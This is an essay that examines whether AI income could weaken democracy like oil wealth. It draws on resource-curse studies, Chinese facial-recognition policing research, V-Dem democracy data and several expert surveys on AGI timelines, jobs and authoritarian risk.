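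The reply is convincing because it explains why long and short studies disagree and why the effect appeared when it did. It also suggests that the danger depends on who receives the money. AI income now goes mainly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes a public fund that would move some of that income to the government. In dictatorships, oil has been most harmful when the government received the income.

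Andersen and colleagues tested the reverse case by studying 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend among oil producers would predict. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. The recovery was limited, as countries whose production peaked after 1980 mostly stopped falling further behind countries without oil. Still, this is some of the best evidence that governments become more responsive when they need their people's money.

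### Norway and democracies that grow rich from AI

Norway had a parliamentary government by 1884 and all adults could vote by 1913, decades before companies found its first large oil field in 1969. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still ranks it among the three most democratic countries in the world. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, publishes the report each year and rates countries with the help of thousands of experts.

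Norway fits a wider pattern. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) used data from 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 to estimate the effect of oil on dictatorships and democracies separately. Greater dependence on natural resources made a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, and the effect grew over time. Resource dependence made no appreciable difference to whether a democracy survived. Wiens and colleagues think this is because citizens of countries such as Norway, Canada and Britain could already monitor and dismiss their leaders when the oil money arrived.

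Large oil and gas discoveries reduce a dictator's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 percent, according to *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024). The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, in which oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was weak. But discoveries of other minerals helped leaders in strong democracies too, so strong institutions may not stop every kind of windfall from keeping leaders in power.

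*Oil discoveries and democracy* points out that averages can also hide large differences between countries, contrasting Norway and Botswana with Venezuela and Nigeria. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades and is now among the least democratic countries in the world. But it was exporting oil long before those elections began, so the collapse of its democracy does not contradict Wiens and colleagues' explanation.

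If AI income works like oil income, a well-established democracy would probably survive it, while a dictatorship would become harder to remove. But the comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Norway's oil money added to what its people earned, whereas AI that replaced workers would bring in new income while eliminating their wages.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are closer to a country whose government does not need its citizens' labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in each and do most of the work. Citizens receive generous benefits but cannot vote their rulers out. The foreign workers have even fewer rights, although the economy would stop without them. People who are essential as a group can therefore have little power if the government can deport and replace any one of them. Neither country was a democracy before it had oil, so they cannot show whether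 citizens of a democracy would lose rights they already had.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI can also make it easier to control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied this in China, where local police buy facial-recognition systems that can help them identify and track protesters. The paper uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, about three million government contracts, and records of 7,837 facial-recognition AI companies.

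Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between areas and for changes that affected the whole country.

It is harder to tell whether police AI reduced unrest, because areas with more unrest buy more police AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather to predict how much unrest each area would have, then checked whether areas with more police AI had less than predicted. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and police purchases do not affect the weather. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was about half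 when police had both AI and high-resolution cameras.

Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments. The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. The estimated reduction is a quarter, but in the simplest version of the calculation the 95 percent range runs from almost nothing to about a half. Some other police measure could also explain part of the result, because the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random.

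Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence for one part of the argument about bargaining power, that a government with AI needs fewer people to keep order.

The companies benefited too. After winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason for the increase is that police contracts give companies access to a lot of data. Repression may therefore help a dictatorship's AI industry, although economists have usually expected dictatorship to hold back innovation. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

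These contracts also made companies about three times as likely to start exporting. Exports were still rare, with only 176 deals among all 7,837 companies. To find these deals, Beraja and colleagues started from a collection of reports on surveillance technology in 75 countries. The collection also includes sales from democracies. For example, the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for a bridge in China, and Brazil's federal police bought investigation software from Israel. A sale does not show how the buyer uses a system or whether it reduces protest in the buyer's country.

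The Chinese results concern one kind of AI and predate language models that can read and summarise millions of private messages. Newer systems could make surveillance much more effective. But a fall in local protests does not show that China's government will last longer, and because China was already a dictatorship, the results do not show that AI could turn a democracy into one.

### Democratic decline since 2000

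At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to Nord and colleagues. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic. The share of people living in autocracies had risen from 50 to 74 percent in twenty years, mostly because V-Dem now classifies India as an autocracy.

V-Dem scores each country's liberal democracy from 0 to 1 and averages the scores in several ways. When the decline began depends on how much weight the average gives to large countries.

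| How V-Dem weights countries | Peak | Fall by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 2012 | 10% |
| By population | 2003 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 2000 | More than 36% |

All three peaks came at least ten years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By 2019 the average weighted by size of economy was at its lowest level in more than fifty years. Capable AI therefore cannot have started the decline. Simpler AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, spread earlier. V-Dem's averages cannot show whether it contributed. The averages also depend largely on experts' judgements, so they would exaggerate the decline if experts had become more pessimistic.

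Long-established democracies are now losing ground too. Six of the ten countries that the V-Dem Institute newly identified as becoming less democratic are in Europe and North America. In 2025 the United States stopped counting as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for how well Congress limits the president fell by a third in one year, although its election scores stayed stable.

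Most working-age Americans still had jobs in 2025, and the government still depended on their taxes. So a country can become less democratic while it still needs its people, and the bargaining power that AI could remove was never enough on its own to protect democracy. The decline of American democracy also makes Norway a less reassuring example for the United States, where the leading AI companies are based. Norway's institutions were strong when its oil money arrived, but American limits on presidential power have weakened before AI has become a major source of government revenue.

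## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Answers to questions about the future of AI can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded and who is asked. The most quoted answers come from an October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The final paper came out in October 2025, so the results can look newer than they are.

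### How wording changed the date

The researchers gave HLMI, meaning machines better and cheaper than people at every task, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, but gave full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116. The survey randomly assigned the questions to groups of 1,714 and 774 people, so the gap almost certainly comes from the questions and not from differences between the groups.

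One plausible reason is that the second group had first estimated when particular jobs would be automated, including one that each person expected to be among the last. Full automation cannot come before any single job is automated, so their final answer had to be at least as late as their date for that job. People who were asked about "every task" from the start may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the hardest ones.

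The question's format also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year in which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach each of several fixed probabilities, while the other half gave the chance of HLMI by each of several fixed years. Asking about fixed years produced a date 17 years later than asking about fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues also asked how far each researcher's own field had come towards human level, then projected that rate of progress forward.

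| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2040 |
| Chance of HLMI by certain years | 2057 |
| Both HLMI formats combined | 2047 |
| Progress so far in their own field, projected forward | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour, both formats combined | 2116 |

With such a spread, no single date from the survey deserves much weight. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more informative. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

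Most researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect a takeoff fast enough to make a small lead decisive. The median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10 percent within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), rising to 60 percent within thirty years.

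### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has surveyed the same panel about AI roughly monthly since mid-2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, about 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the public.

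In April and May 2026, LEAP members forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

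The 2050 date applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. The panel could also take years to agree that a system met the definition, so the system itself could arrive earlier than the forecast date.

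A much smaller group expects AGI far sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on risks to humanity's survival polled attendees, most of them leaders in AI safety, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of jobs in the 2025 economy.

| Group | Asked in | What has to arrive | Median date or 50% chance |
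|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines able to do over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, even though their definition includes physical jobs, which several of them said had made their answers later. The difference must therefore come mostly from who was surveyed. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make a career of preventing AI disasters, and so is less likely to be invited to such a summit. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the guests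 represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group leaned that way.

Most of the 111 American national security specialists who answered one survey also expected systems resembling AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. But 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may not be typical of their profession. The institute ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

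Grace and colleagues invited researchers based on where they had published, regardless of their views on AGI, so their sample is the least selected for opinion, but their survey is also the oldest. The LEAP experts are a reasonable compromise, since the institute chose them for their prominence in several fields, but they disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

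### Jobs if AI advances quickly

The most detailed survey about work is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and only 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

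Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do in 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

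Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast that 55 percent of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, meaning that they had a job or were looking for one. That is down from about 62.6 percent in 2025, and they attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Without assuming any scenario, they forecast 58 percent. The typical 80 percent range for the rapid scenario was wide, from 45.5 to 61 percent, but even its low end would leave nearly half of adults in the labour force. They expected the economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5 percent without assuming any scenario.

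These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the models of full automation. Employers would have twenty years to adopt machines that could already outdo people at most tasks, yet the economists expected a smaller fall in participation than many would guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that they cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Those obstacles are real, but economists know them mainly from technologies that left people plenty of other work to do.

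The participation rate also does not measure pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages could collapse while everyone kept working, so 55 percent participation would not rule out the collapse that worries them. The economists did expect ownership to become more concentrated. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the richest tenth of American households would hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

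LEAP members answered similar questions in June and July 2026 and expected faster growth. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for advanced economies in 2050 is 5 percent a year, more than double the recent rate. Growth in developing countries would rise less, from 4.4 percent in 2025 to close to 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Some forecasters argued that AI would stop workers in poor countries from moving into more productive jobs, and that robots would bring factories back to rich countries.

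### Why economists disagree

Two economists can disagree about the future because one expects better AI than the other does, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first kind of disagreement was the main one. Karger and colleagues could separate the two because each participant gave a probability for each scenario and a forecast of what would happen in it.

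Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over the economy in the long run was about the effects of rapid AI progress, rather than its likelihood. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both instead give it a 20 percent chance, but one thinks it would add nothing to growth and the other thinks it would add five points, their forecasts differ by a full point.

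Better AI in the next few years would not by itself settle the argument about jobs. An economist who raised their estimate of the rapid scenario's probability from 14 to 100 percent could still expect most people to keep working. Evidence on how quickly employers replace people once machines can do their jobs would change more minds.

The effects economists expect also shape which policies they support. About 72 percent favoured retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI, and they thought it would raise participation by about one percentage point in the rapid scenario. Only 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee, compared with 48 and 57 percent of the public. Nearly half the economists opposed a tax on compute, one way to share the income from machines if wages collapsed. Retraining makes sense if people have other jobs to move to, but it would do little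 if machines could do those jobs too.

### Democracy and control

In May and June 2026, LEAP members forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia count as authoritarian now, while the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada count as democracies. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian and a 5 percent chance that at least three would, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

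The first forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress, so comparing the two understates how much the panel thinks speed matters. The threshold is also high. The panel used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which places "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states, so a country could lose fair elections without being counted as authoritarian. Other indexes use different thresholds, and V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy.

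The forecasters who expected more authoritarian states mostly mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression. These uses of AI would strengthen a government even if every citizen had a job. Harari argues that people lose power because nobody needs them. That could take much longer than the fourteen years the question covered, so these forecasts are weak evidence for or against his argument.

AI researchers had similar priorities in 2023. Grace and colleagues listed eleven possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control people came third by the share of researchers who chose "extreme concern", and 73 percent chose either "substantial" or "extreme". Automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth. The answers do not show whether researchers ranked it low because it seemed unlikely, far away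 or less terrible than the other problems.

The safety leaders worried more about who would control AI. Forty-three of the 59 wanted their field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over a country or the world. Their answers may partly reflect several popular memos written for the summit, which made the same case. The organiser thought many had answered before seeing the memos, but did not have complete data.

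### A question that forecasters could read in two ways

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those of Karger and colleagues. It asked panel members to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' prediction for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute originally reported as the chance they gave that scenario.

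The expected share of votes for rapid progress is different from the probability that most of the panel will vote for it. One expert might be sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone votes for rapid, and a 77 percent chance that no one does. Both could reasonably answer 23 percent, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

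Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also agreed to make clear that choosing a scenario meant only that it was the best match of the three. This matters most for the slow scenario, which includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, because anyone who expected less progress than that still had to choose it. Likewise, the economists' 14 percent is the chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest of the three, not the chance that all of it will come true.

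Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Forecasts of AGI dates are unlikely to be off by such a large factor, because most people give AGI a substantial chance, but this result is a reason to distrust small percentages such as the 5 percent for three new authoritarian states.

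### How earlier predictions turned out

Experts have a poor record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts did so about as often as other people, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to the newer ones.

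Recent surveys still fit this pattern. Researchers surveyed in 2023 placed HLMI 24 years ahead, and LEAP experts surveyed in 2026 placed AGI 24 years ahead too. This suggests that some experts choose a distance that feels safe, far enough away to allow for surprises and close enough to take seriously. It doesn't prove that the expected date keeps receding, because the surveys used different definitions. The safety leaders' median was only seven years ahead, so it can be checked much sooner.

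Forecasts of specific achievements have recently been wrong in the other direction. In August and September 2025, LEAP members estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The experts' median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Many doubters thought current AI could only apply known techniques, and several pointed out that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years.

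OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, who guided the search for that proof, credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is at least substantial help, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Some forecasters had based low estimates on the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, but the solutions came well before most of them expected.

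One surprise does not discredit a panel, because events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. It does favour the members who thought success more likely. The most optimistic quarter of experts had given success at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and the least optimistic quarter had given it 10 percent or less. An early success is therefore at least five times as likely if the optimists were right about mathematics as if the pessimists were. It is less certain that the optimists are also right about the rest of human work, since computers can check proofs but not most of what professionals do.

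Other forecasts were also too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP member, compares many of them with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was around 2054. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

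Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Some of them were further off, including Elon Musk, who in December 2024 called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Superforecasters' general skill has not given them a clear advantage on longer-term questions either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

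All the surveys that gave dates for AGI or forecasts about jobs and democracy closed before the strongest evidence of late 2026, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, METR's new time horizon measurements and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The gap is three years for the AI researchers, nine months for the safety leaders and four to six months for the 2026 LEAP surveys. Even a few months can matter. In the spring of 2026, LEAP experts expected the best AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, but METR measured an AI at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

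Some LEAP members would probably give earlier dates now. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters had already raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, although most individual answers changed little. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts show how much a group can revise its views after such evidence, but its members already expected fast progress, so their revisions are weak evidence of how a broader panel would respond.

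The surprises are much less informative about work and politics. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even people with excellent records of predicting AI's abilities have done worse at predicting the politics of AI. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years in which most of the technical predictions came true and most of the political and cultural ones did not. So a panel that underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics could be either too pessimistic or too optimistic about democracy.

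AI systems might eventually forecast better than any of these groups. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened first. The forecasts of jobs and authoritarian states under rapid progress are conditional, so nobody will be able to score them if AI progress turns out to be moderate in 2030.
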